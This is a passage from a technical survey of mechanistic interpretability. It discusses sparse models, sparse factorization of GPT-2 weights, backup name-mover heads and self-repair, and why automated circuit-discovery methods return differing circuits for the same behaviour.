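Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, compared a larger set of concepts in one of OpenAI's published sparse models. The concepts are 43 kinds of Python syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as `print` and `list`. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write 50 snippets for each pairing of a construct with an object, for example a loop that uses `print`.
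2. At the last token, record which of the 2,048 values that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream exceed a threshold. The paper calls these values neurons.
3. For each construct, keep only the neurons that are consistently active whatever object it appears with, and do the same for each object.
4. Remove the neurons that also respond to the keyword alone, for example to "break" in a comment.

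At the strictest setting, this left 10 of 16 neurons in the sixth of eight layers for a group of six constructs, and 32 of 55 for a group of 18 others. It left none of the 36 neurons for built-in objects, so those neurons may respond only to the words. The paper reports the first result as 62.5%, a very precise figure for only 16 neurons.

The six constructs in the first group are `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. Their meanings have little in common, but each is a complete statement with no indented block below it. In the fourth layer, their remaining neurons overlapped enough to form a single cluster. Later the cluster spread out, but its members stayed closer to each other than to other concepts. Wilam concludes that the model organises syntax by computational structure rather than meaning.

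The data don't clearly support that conclusion. A valid `break` always sits inside a loop, so a neuron that survives step 4 might detect the loop instead. A neuron that is active on nearly all Python code would also survive step 3 for every concept, and 19 of the constructs have no keyword, so step 4 can't be run on them. The paper describes its 1,276 pairings as every combination of 43 constructs and 63 objects, but there are 2,709 such combinations, so step 3 probably covered fewer cases than the paper describes.

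The study also includes no interventions, so it can't show that the model uses any of these neurons to process the construct, or that removing the neurons shared by `break` and `import` would harm both. The overlapping activity it finds may or may not come from overlapping circuits.

### Factoring an existing model

Training a sparse model from scratch takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense one of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers far faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable.

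Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model instead. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain mostly zeros. For a sample of the layer's inputs h, they minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

while limiting the number of nonzero entries in A and B. The algorithm improves one matrix while holding the other fixed, then switches. Each unit reads through one column of A and writes through the matching row of B. It is therefore a rank-one piece of the weights, like a subcomponent in VPD, but with few connections.

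In GPT-2 small, they replaced the matrix that carries the ninth layer's neuron outputs back to the residual stream. It has about 2.36 million weights. A and B together had half or a quarter as many nonzero entries, spread over 768 units:

| Replacement | Tokens used to fit it | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, half the entries | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Sparse factors, a quarter of the entries | 16,384 | 0.0083 |
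| Transcoder with 3,072 features | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| VPD trained to match the matrix's output | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |

To find a circuit, they rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablate the rest. On all four tasks tested, circuits of sparse units needed fewer connections than circuits from the transcoders or VPD. When they used zero ablation instead of mean ablation, the greater-than task needed 12,303 connections with the sparser factors and 184,320 with the transcoder.

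Most of that difference comes from the number of connections per unit. A transcoder feature here has 3,840 connections, so 184,320 connections correspond to 48 features. The sparser factors average 768 connections per unit, so their circuit has roughly 16 units, about a third as many, each with a fifth as many connections on average. The sparser factors also raised the loss more, so they were a less accurate replacement. When Yan and colleagues replaced a whole MLP layer, the advantage was less consistent, and transcoders did as well on several tests.

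These circuits also cover only one matrix, while the rest of the model runs normally. In one version, three units kept 96% of the score on a documentation-completion task, but it's hard to tell how much they contribute without knowing how much of the score remains with no units. The same caution applies to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model in which replacing one matrix left the loss essentially unchanged.

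A more demanding experiment replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with versions that had about 32% as many nonzero entries. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after fine-tuning the nonzero values. A model trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with about the same number of nonzero weights. Its training used 2.88 billion tokens, while this experiment used 20.6 million, not counting the original training of GPT-2. The fine-tuning rewarded accurate predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the fine-tuned model may no longer compute its answers the way GPT-2 does.

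The two models needed circuits of similar size on two tasks. On IOI and the documentation task, removing the sparse-trained model's selected units did little or no harm to its performance. However, the researchers could remove only MLP neurons from that model, while IOI in GPT-2 depends heavily on attention heads. The sparse-trained model also kept a third of its weights, which made it far denser than OpenAI's sparsest models.

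Sparse factors don't guarantee separate circuits either. The replaced matrix has only 768 units, as many as the residual stream has dimensions, so if it carries more than 768 independent computations, some units must be used in several. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units depend on the starting point, the sample of text and the sparsity limit, and that the units can interact through the neurons' nonlinearity.

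### What a sparse circuit says about a dense model

The superposition hypothesis suggests that a dense network is a compressed version of a larger sparse one. If so, a sparse model might show the same circuits with less interference. Gao and colleagues have some evidence for this. Dense and sparse models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. The bracket mistake, which the researchers predicted from a sparse circuit, also appears in dense models of similar ability.

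To try to link the two kinds of model directly, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewarded accurate translation, and it also rewarded matching the dense model's output when a run switched from one model to the other partway through.

One test used two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. Changing the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single, and sending that change across the bridge to the dense model, steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

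A sparse model's circuits may differ from a dense model's, because a sparsity limit changes which solutions training favours. A dense model could reach the same answer through many weak connections or several routes that the limit would rule out. Similar errors don't settle this, since two different ways of averaging over brackets would both fail on long lists. The bridge experiment is more direct, but the researchers had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, and each test changed only one channel. The experiment shows that the dense model has a usable direction for quote type, but not that it finds and copies the quote through the same steps as the sparse model.

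For now, a clean sparse circuit is better treated as a hypothesis about a dense model than as a description of it. The bracket prediction shows that such hypotheses can be useful. To confirm one, a researcher would still have to trace the steps in the dense model and check what else the components involved do.

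## Several routes to the same answer

The sparse model that counts brackets computes the same average by two routes, and the search for its smallest circuit dropped one of them. Cleaner components don't solve this problem, because it concerns how whole circuits combine. To find every circuit behind a behaviour, a researcher has to remove routes together as well as one at a time.

### How two routes can combine

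Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe language models as coalitions of parallel mechanisms, which can reinforce, inhibit, replace or compensate for one another. Removing the mechanisms gives different results in each case. Suppose two routes, A and B, together produce a logit difference of 3. The table shows how far it falls when a researcher removes them:

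| How the routes combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both are needed | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| They add up (2 from A, 1 from B) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| They oppose each other (4 from A, −1 from B) | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| B is a backup that can replace 2 of A's 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The interaction is the fall from removing both routes minus the sum of the falls from removing each one alone. It is positive when the routes can substitute for each other, negative when they depend on each other, and zero when each contributes a fixed amount. It doesn't distinguish a backup from a route that is always active, so the researcher also has to check what B contributes while A is still working.

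Earlier examples fit several of these rows. The size and last-digit paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku are both needed. The contributions of the two bracket-closing subcomponents that VPD found nearly add up, since their effects on the odds multiplied, as happens when contributions to a logit add. Factual recall can involve both addition and opposition. In the Michael Jordan example, one path raises the scores of sports in general and the other raises the score of basketball, so both contribute to the right answer. Queloz and Beckmann also quote the researcher Jacob Andreas, who in 2024 described language models as collections of competing mechanisms, such as a circuit that retrieves knowledge and another that copies from the prompt.

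The classification also depends on the measure. Suppose two routes each add 5 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, which would otherwise be zero. The right answer has a probability of 99.995% with both routes, 99.3% with one, and 50% with neither. The routes' effects add up exactly in logits, but someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that either route is enough.

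### Two copies of one signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, works through the smallest example of a network with two routes that are each sufficient to produce the correct output. The network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so Y always equals X.

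The four candidate circuits are A, B, both, and neither. We test a candidate by setting every component outside it to 0. If only A remains, Y equals A, which equals X, so the circuit is always right. The same is true if only B remains, or if both do. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. Three of the four candidates therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

Preferring small circuits eliminates the pair, which is the only complete description, and leaves A and B tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any scoring rule that treats the two components alike gives the two circuits equal scores.

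What does help is to set one component at a time and compare the network's output with each circuit's prediction:

| Intervention | Network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | **0** | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | **0** | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 | 1 |

The bold entries are wrong for one value of X. For example, the circuit with only A predicts an output of 0 when A is 0, but the network can still output 1 through B. If X is 1 half the time and all five rows count equally, each single-component circuit is wrong in 20% of cases and the pair is never wrong.

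Knocking out A in the network and seeing no change would not have been enough to show a second route, because removing a useless component also changes nothing. The evidence comes from comparing that result with what a proposed circuit predicts. The experimenter in this example also knows where both copies are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that routes in a large network may be redundant only in some contexts, and that nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

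### The same tests on an AND circuit

If the last step is changed so that Y is 1 only when A and B are both 1, the network still outputs X. But A alone no longer reproduces the behaviour, because the output is always 0 when B is set to 0. Only A and B together reproduce it, so the ordinary test finds the full circuit without extra interventions.

Noising and denoising give opposite results for the two networks, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that takes its input from A and B. When the clean input is X = 1 and the corrupted input is X = 0, noising one component at a time finds both parts of the AND circuit and neither part of the OR circuit, while denoising does the reverse.

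This matters for automated searches such as ACDC (automated circuit discovery), a widely used method that repeatedly deletes the connections whose removal changes the output least. On the OR network, it can delete A without any effect, after which B becomes essential and stays. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) observes that such a search has to select which redundant connections to keep, and that small differences in the inputs can change the selection.

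Whether a circuit counts as OR or AND also depends on which output the researcher wants to explain. Suppose the researcher wants to explain why the network outputs 0, so X = 0 is now the clean input and X = 1 the corrupted one. Corrupting A alone changes the OR network's output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND network's output at 0. The OR network therefore needs both of its components to produce a 0, while the AND network needs only one.

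*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for AND and OR gates in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, along with "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add up. The AND gates nearly always combine heads with different functions. The OR gates usually span the shortest distance, connecting functions in nearby layers, while the ADDER gates tend to combine early layers with late ones.

### How VPD treats two sufficient routes

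The two-copy network also shows a limit of VPD, the adversarial parameter decomposition method. Bushnaq and colleagues require that any set of pieces containing the important ones reproduce the output, and that as few pieces as possible count as important on each input. The argument below is a deduction from these requirements, not a result from their experiments.

Suppose one piece of the OR network's weights produces A and another produces B. When X is 1, there are four ways to mark them:

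| Marked as important | What the test may remove | Output | Important pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A, B or both | 0 if both are missing | 0 |
| A only | B | Always 1 | 1 |
| B only | A | Always 1 | 1 |
| Both | Nothing | Always 1 | 2 |

Marking only A or only B passes the test with the same penalty. Marking both also passes but doubles the penalty, so the rule penalizes the complete answer more. An importance of 0 for B could therefore mean that B does nothing, or that B duplicates something the test has left in place. The AND network doesn't have this ambiguity, because removing either piece changes the output, so both must count as important.

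The penalties used in training don't resolve the ambiguity either. If Y = min(1, A + B), which two ReLUs can compute, the output is 1 whenever the two importance values sum to at least 1. At the start of training, when the exponent in the importance penalty is 2, values of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.5, while values of 1 and 0 have a penalty of 1. At the end, when the exponent is 0.4, the penalties are about 1.52 and 1. The penalty is therefore lower for an equal split at first and lower for a single route later, with the choice of route being arbitrary.

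The frequency penalty could even make the routes look specialised. Suppose X is 1 on 100 tokens in a batch of 1,000, and routes A and B are both active on all 100. Marking A as important on all 100 gives a frequency penalty of 0.67. Marking A as important on 50 of them and B on the other 50 gives 0.57, with the same importance penalty. The loss is therefore lower when the two routes are assigned different tokens, though training might not find this division. If A and B are in the same layer, a single rank-one piece could also write to both, making two routes appear as one.

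### Name movers and their backups

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the best-studied case of parallel routes in a language model. It ends in attention heads called name movers, which attend from the last token of the prompt to the name that occurs once and copy it, raising that name's logit. Wang and colleagues identified three main name movers and eight backups, as well as negative name movers that lower the correct name's logit.

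Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how these heads combine, using prompts with an average logit difference of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Fall when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together has almost twice the effect of removing each one separately and adding up the results. For a random set of eleven heads, the two are roughly equal. The main heads and the backups can therefore partly replace each other. About half of the logit difference remains with all eleven removed, so other parts of the model also contribute.

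This compensation is called self-repair, or the hydra effect, after a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues. It makes importance scores misleading. The main heads look unimportant because the backups make up for the damage, and the backups look unimportant because they do little while the main heads are working.

Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference, before and after removing the main name movers:

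| Heads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups supply only about half of the repair. The other heads supply the rest, each contributing under 0.01 on average, compared with about 0.14 for each backup. Part of this probably comes from negative name movers that push less strongly against "Mary" once the main heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution changed, one of the negative name movers repeatedly came near the top.

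The backups are also partly active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57. When Gong and colleagues weakened the main name movers in steps of a quarter, the backups' output grew steadily, by a total of 15%. In one backup, a head in the eleventh of the model's 12 layers, the direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. The difference between a backup and a route that is always active is therefore a matter of degree.

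### Searching for what becomes important

No score based only on each head's activation, gradient and separate effect in the intact model can identify a perfect backup. A backup that has no effect until the main route fails looks exactly like a useless component. Conditional Co-Ablation, or CoAx, therefore compares each head's effect before and after the main route is removed:

1. **Choose the primary set.** The researcher supplies the components already known to produce the behaviour. For IOI, these are the three main name movers.
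2. **Test the intact model.** Remove each of the other 141 heads separately and measure how much the output changes.
3. **Remove the primary set.** Switch off all three name movers together and record the new output as a baseline.
4. **Test again.** With the primary set still off, remove each of the other heads separately and measure how much the output changes from the new baseline.
5. **Subtract.** A head's score is its effect in step 4 minus its effect in step 2. Rank the heads by this score.

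If removing a head has an effect of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.08 after the name movers are removed, its score is 0.07. A generally important head with effects of 0.50 and 0.51 scores only 0.01. The effect is the variance of the changes to the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. This is twice what Turner and colleagues called effectiveness. It covers the whole output distribution, so the method doesn't require specifying the correct answer.

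For IOI, the procedure takes 283 runs over 96 prompts, plus the original run. Testing every pair of the 141 heads would take 9,870 runs. CoAx shows that a backup head matters more once the whole set of main heads is removed, but not which main head it replaces.

Gong and colleagues measured success by the chance that a known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking heads by their effects in the intact model scored 0.60, by their effects after removal 0.76, and by the difference between the two 0.94. A gradient-based method that also compared the two states did equally well, so the comparison matters more than how each effect is measured. Another version of the paper gives 0.91 for CoAx and 0.82 for its best competitor, a gradient method that scores only 0.67 in the version with 0.94. CoAx beats that method in both versions, but the size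 of its advantage is less certain.

CoAx ranks the eight known backup heads highly on average, but its top eight heads include only four of them, and its top twenty include six. The other heads in the top ranks aren't necessarily errors, because the known backups may not be the only heads that compensate.

### Ruling out other explanations

Removing any important heads disturbs the model, so a head could become more important for reasons unrelated to backup. Gong and colleagues ran several controls:

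- **Other primary sets.** They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and average depth. Removing the 16 closest matches gave scores of about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.
- **Depth.** All eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers alone, CoAx still scored 0.91.
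- **Normalisation.** Removing heads changes the size of the residual stream, and the model's normalisation steps then rescale everything that remains. With the scale held at its original value, the score rose to 0.98.
- **Type of ablation.** Zero ablation can put the model in an unnatural state, but mean and resampling ablation gave slightly higher scores (0.97 and 0.96).
- **Circular labels.** Researchers had originally identified the backups by knocking out the name movers, which gives CoAx an advantage. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads from attention patterns and contributions in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.98 on it.

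To test whether the selected heads cause the repair, the name movers were removed and the selected heads were held at their original outputs so they could not compensate. Holding CoAx's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. But holding the eight heads most active alongside the name movers lowered it by 1.97. A large fall therefore shows that the heads matter once the name movers are removed, but not that they are the missing backups.

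That simpler method, which ranks heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers, also scored 0.93 on the known backups without removing anything. Gong and colleagues tried to separate the two methods by removing each one's top eight heads together with the name movers, and comparing the result with removing the known backups. The logit differences were apart by an average of 0.99 for CoAx, 1.79 for the simpler method and 1.24 for random heads. CoAx matched the known backups best, but its advantage over random heads was modest. On the full output distribution, it matched them much better than random heads did, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47.

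Adding CoAx's heads to the circuit made it respond to damage more like the full model. When Gong and colleagues kept only the circuit's heads and then removed the name movers, the resulting fall differed from the full model's by 0.47 on average. The gap was 0.24 with CoAx's eight heads added and 0.30 with the known backups. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after removal reduced it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a known backup. A circuit can therefore respond to damage much like the full model without containing the right heads.

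### Redundancy outside the IOI circuit

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only one with documented backups, so tests on other circuits have to be less direct. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx's scores with how much each head compensated, across four types of head and three prompt formats. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. CoAx can therefore help identify candidates, but its ranking is a poor guide to how much each one compensates.

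They also tested induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion parameters, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by CoAx. Removing the CoAx heads did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model, and more than removing the next ten induction heads in five of the eight. Averaged across model families, though, a gradient method applied to the intact model did about as well as CoAx.

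These results suggest that redundancy is common in induction circuits, but the fact that removing extra heads does more damage doesn't show that those heads are backups. Some might have been active all along, and others might contribute to the task in a different way.

CoAx's results also depend on which heads are in the primary set. One main name mover was enough to recover most of the IOI backups, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.74. A researcher who starts with the wrong circuit may therefore get a ranking of heads that compensate for something else.

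## Different circuits that fit the same behaviour

A search for backups has to start from a known circuit. For most behaviours, nobody has traced a circuit by hand, so researchers use automated searches, which can return very different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model. The model may contain several mechanisms for that behaviour, or just one that each search captures differently.

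### How a search chooses a subgraph

Most searches start from a graph of the whole model. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects a component to each later component that reads its output from the residual stream. A head has separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values. For GPT-2 small, this graph has about 32,500 edges.

ACDC works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the original output by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, so each decision affects the later ones.

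Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster, because it estimates the effect of every edge from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the corrupted and the clean prompt by the gradient of the task score, and keeps the k edges with the largest results. A single gradient can mislead if the score doesn't change steadily. A variant called EAP-IG therefore moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps and averages the gradients. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a further variant, CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step:

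EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 3 to 4, with a gradient of 1 in the first step and 0.2 in the second. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and CEAP gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2. CEAP's score is higher because most of the activation's change happened while the gradient was large.

A third approach, used by Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, trains an on-off mask as Gao and colleagues did for their sparse models, but with one number for each edge instead of each node. Edge Pruning fills the deleted edges with activations from other inputs, while DiscoGP sets them to zero, so its circuits have to work without activations from the rest of the model.

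### Why two searches can disagree

Researchers usually compare two circuits by intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%.

This overlap can be low for reasons unrelated to the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC examines the heads within a layer. Those heads run in parallel, so no order is more correct than another. The resulting IOI circuits had about 353 edges each, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, out of 608 that appeared in at least one. EAP's circuits changed when the prompts used different names.

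Lenient scoring also accounts for some of the variety among circuits. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from different random starting points. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when circuits had to match the model's full output distribution, but by only 6.4% when they just had to get the task right.

The circuit found also depends on the choice of prompts, because a task has no formal definition. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that in practice researchers use a dataset of examples instead. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

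### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each subgraph of this network on its own, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly.

They then tried to explain each circuit by labelling its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 0.75 count. Either label is acceptable as long as the labels of later neurons are consistent with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

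Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, including when the researchers swapped in values from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

These numbers don't mean that the network runs 85 mechanisms, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and all the labellings of one circuit describe the same neurons with the same activations. But the usual tests accept all of these explanations, even though many contradict each other. Preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow them down to one.

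The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search skipped the densest circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less unused capacity. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so we can't infer from these counts how many explanations to expect there. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

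### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small on purpose. They used DiscoGP to find a first circuit, R, and then searched again with an extra penalty on reusing its edges:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, l_e is the trained number for edge e, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the search is to keep the edge. They found these two circuits for IOI:

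| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy means ranking the right name above the other one, so guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 edges out of 2,351, an overlap of 4.1%. This is about twice the overlap expected from two random sets of the same sizes (about 46 edges, or 1.9%), though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Without the penalty, two runs from different starting points overlapped by 18.5%. The search therefore tends to select certain edges, but it can find a circuit without most of them. Pairs of circuits for eight other sets of grammar and coding prompts overlapped by 5.1% to 11%.

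The two IOI circuits differ much less in their components. They contain 68% and 73% of the model's heads and MLP layers, and these sets overlap by 64%. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. The two circuits therefore mostly connect the same components in different ways.

In another test, Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times. The 20 circuits averaged about 929 edges and together used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all of them. The researchers conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core.

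However, requiring an edge to appear in every run can exclude much of the true core. Suppose the core has 100 edges and each run misses a random 10% of them. The chance that a core edge appears in all 20 runs is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the intersection would contain about 12 of the 100. Keeping the edges that appear in most runs would recover nearly the whole core.

### Three edges that solve IOI

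Chen and colleagues found that three of those 11 edges reach 86.7% accuracy when every other edge carries zero. The three form a single chain in which the token embeddings feed the first MLP layer, that layer feeds the values of one attention head in the eleventh layer, and the head writes to the output.

This head is one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers. It normally makes the correct name less likely, so it is a strange choice for a circuit that produces that name.

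This probably happens because zeroing the other edges changes what the head does. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. It then lowers "John", which occurs twice, about twice as much as "Mary". Suppose the head lowers a name by 3 times the share of attention it gives that name, and the prompt has 15 tokens. "John" loses 0.4 and "Mary" loses 0.2, so the net effect favours "Mary" by 0.2. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers "Mary" more than "John".

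This explanation is a deduction from the circuit's layout, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it. If it is right, the three edges solve IOI by a method that the intact model doesn't use. Training a mask can find such methods because it selects whatever works in the damaged network, much as ordinary training selects weights.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, which they take as evidence that no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below guessing, and they don't explain the drop. It is hard to explain if the edges matter only as a chain, because removing one edge would already break the chain.

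When the search could not use the three edges, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but it did find sparse, accurate circuits for each of the two name orders separately. In one order, the correct name is always the first one mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit that favours the first name would get every prompt in the first order right without identifying the indirect object. Success on one order is therefore weak evidence of another IOI mechanism.

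### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits for one task, based on how many subgraphs a model contains. The argument has three steps:

1. Treat the output as a sum, in which each edge that remains adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt.
2. Round the outputs to some precision. If there are more circuits of a given size than there are possible rounded outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output on every prompt. If there are enough more, two of them also have a low overlap.
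3. If both circuits' logits stay close enough to the full model's, both give the same answers as the full model. "Close enough" means within half of the top answer's lead over the next one.

The first step leaves out normalisation and assumes that the effects of edges add up. That is reasonable for small changes, but the IOI circuits delete about 96% of the model's edges. The second step shows only that two circuits behave like each other, so the proof has to assume separately that they behave like the full model.

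The counting argument also weakens with each added prompt, because each one multiplies the number of possible outputs. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts, one for each head and MLP layer. That allows at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If each prompt's score can take 100 distinguishable values, 23 prompts have 10⁴⁶ possible combinations of scores, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. It makes alternative circuits plausible, but the evidence that they exist in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

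### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues draw a different conclusion from a similar variety of circuits, although the two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu. Their model is given five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and must produce the target next. They varied how common the words were in the training data, which doesn't change the task, using four frequency bands and a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

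They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits. The circuits initially looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands, though only by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words.

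To find out whether these differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested cross-condition transfer, which means running a circuit found under one condition on inputs from another. They started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly on their own band. The table shows how far they raised accuracy:

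| Model | On their own band | On the other bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The added edges helped almost as much on the other bands. Equal numbers of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. Only 1% to 2% of the supposedly specialised edges appeared in all three runs for their band.

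The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4b, but the edges found in at least three recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Keeping the edges found in most conditions therefore reveals a shared core that would be missed by keeping only those found in all of them, as in the example of 20 noisy runs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

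The small advantage that remained on an edge's own band (0.016 to 0.029) disappeared under zero ablation, but this is weak evidence because the larger models hardly worked under zero ablation. The transfer test can miss advantages below roughly 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found similar results for transfer and for the shared core, but did not find consistently larger circuits for rarer words.

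### Scoring edges or whole components

A circuit's score also depends on which edges the researcher leaves active. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, so if the search selected one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, all 100 stay active.

Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions both by themselves and at the source level. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 0.22 in Pythia-70m and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges by themselves scored only about 0.12, so source-level scoring made a circuit that missed most of the computation look almost complete.

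This inflation can also hide differences between circuits. Circuits A and B for IOI each contain about 70% of GPT-2's components, so source-level scoring would run much of the same model for both. Studies that compare circuits by their heads alone can also miss differences, because two circuits can use the same heads with different connections.

### A control with two known mechanisms

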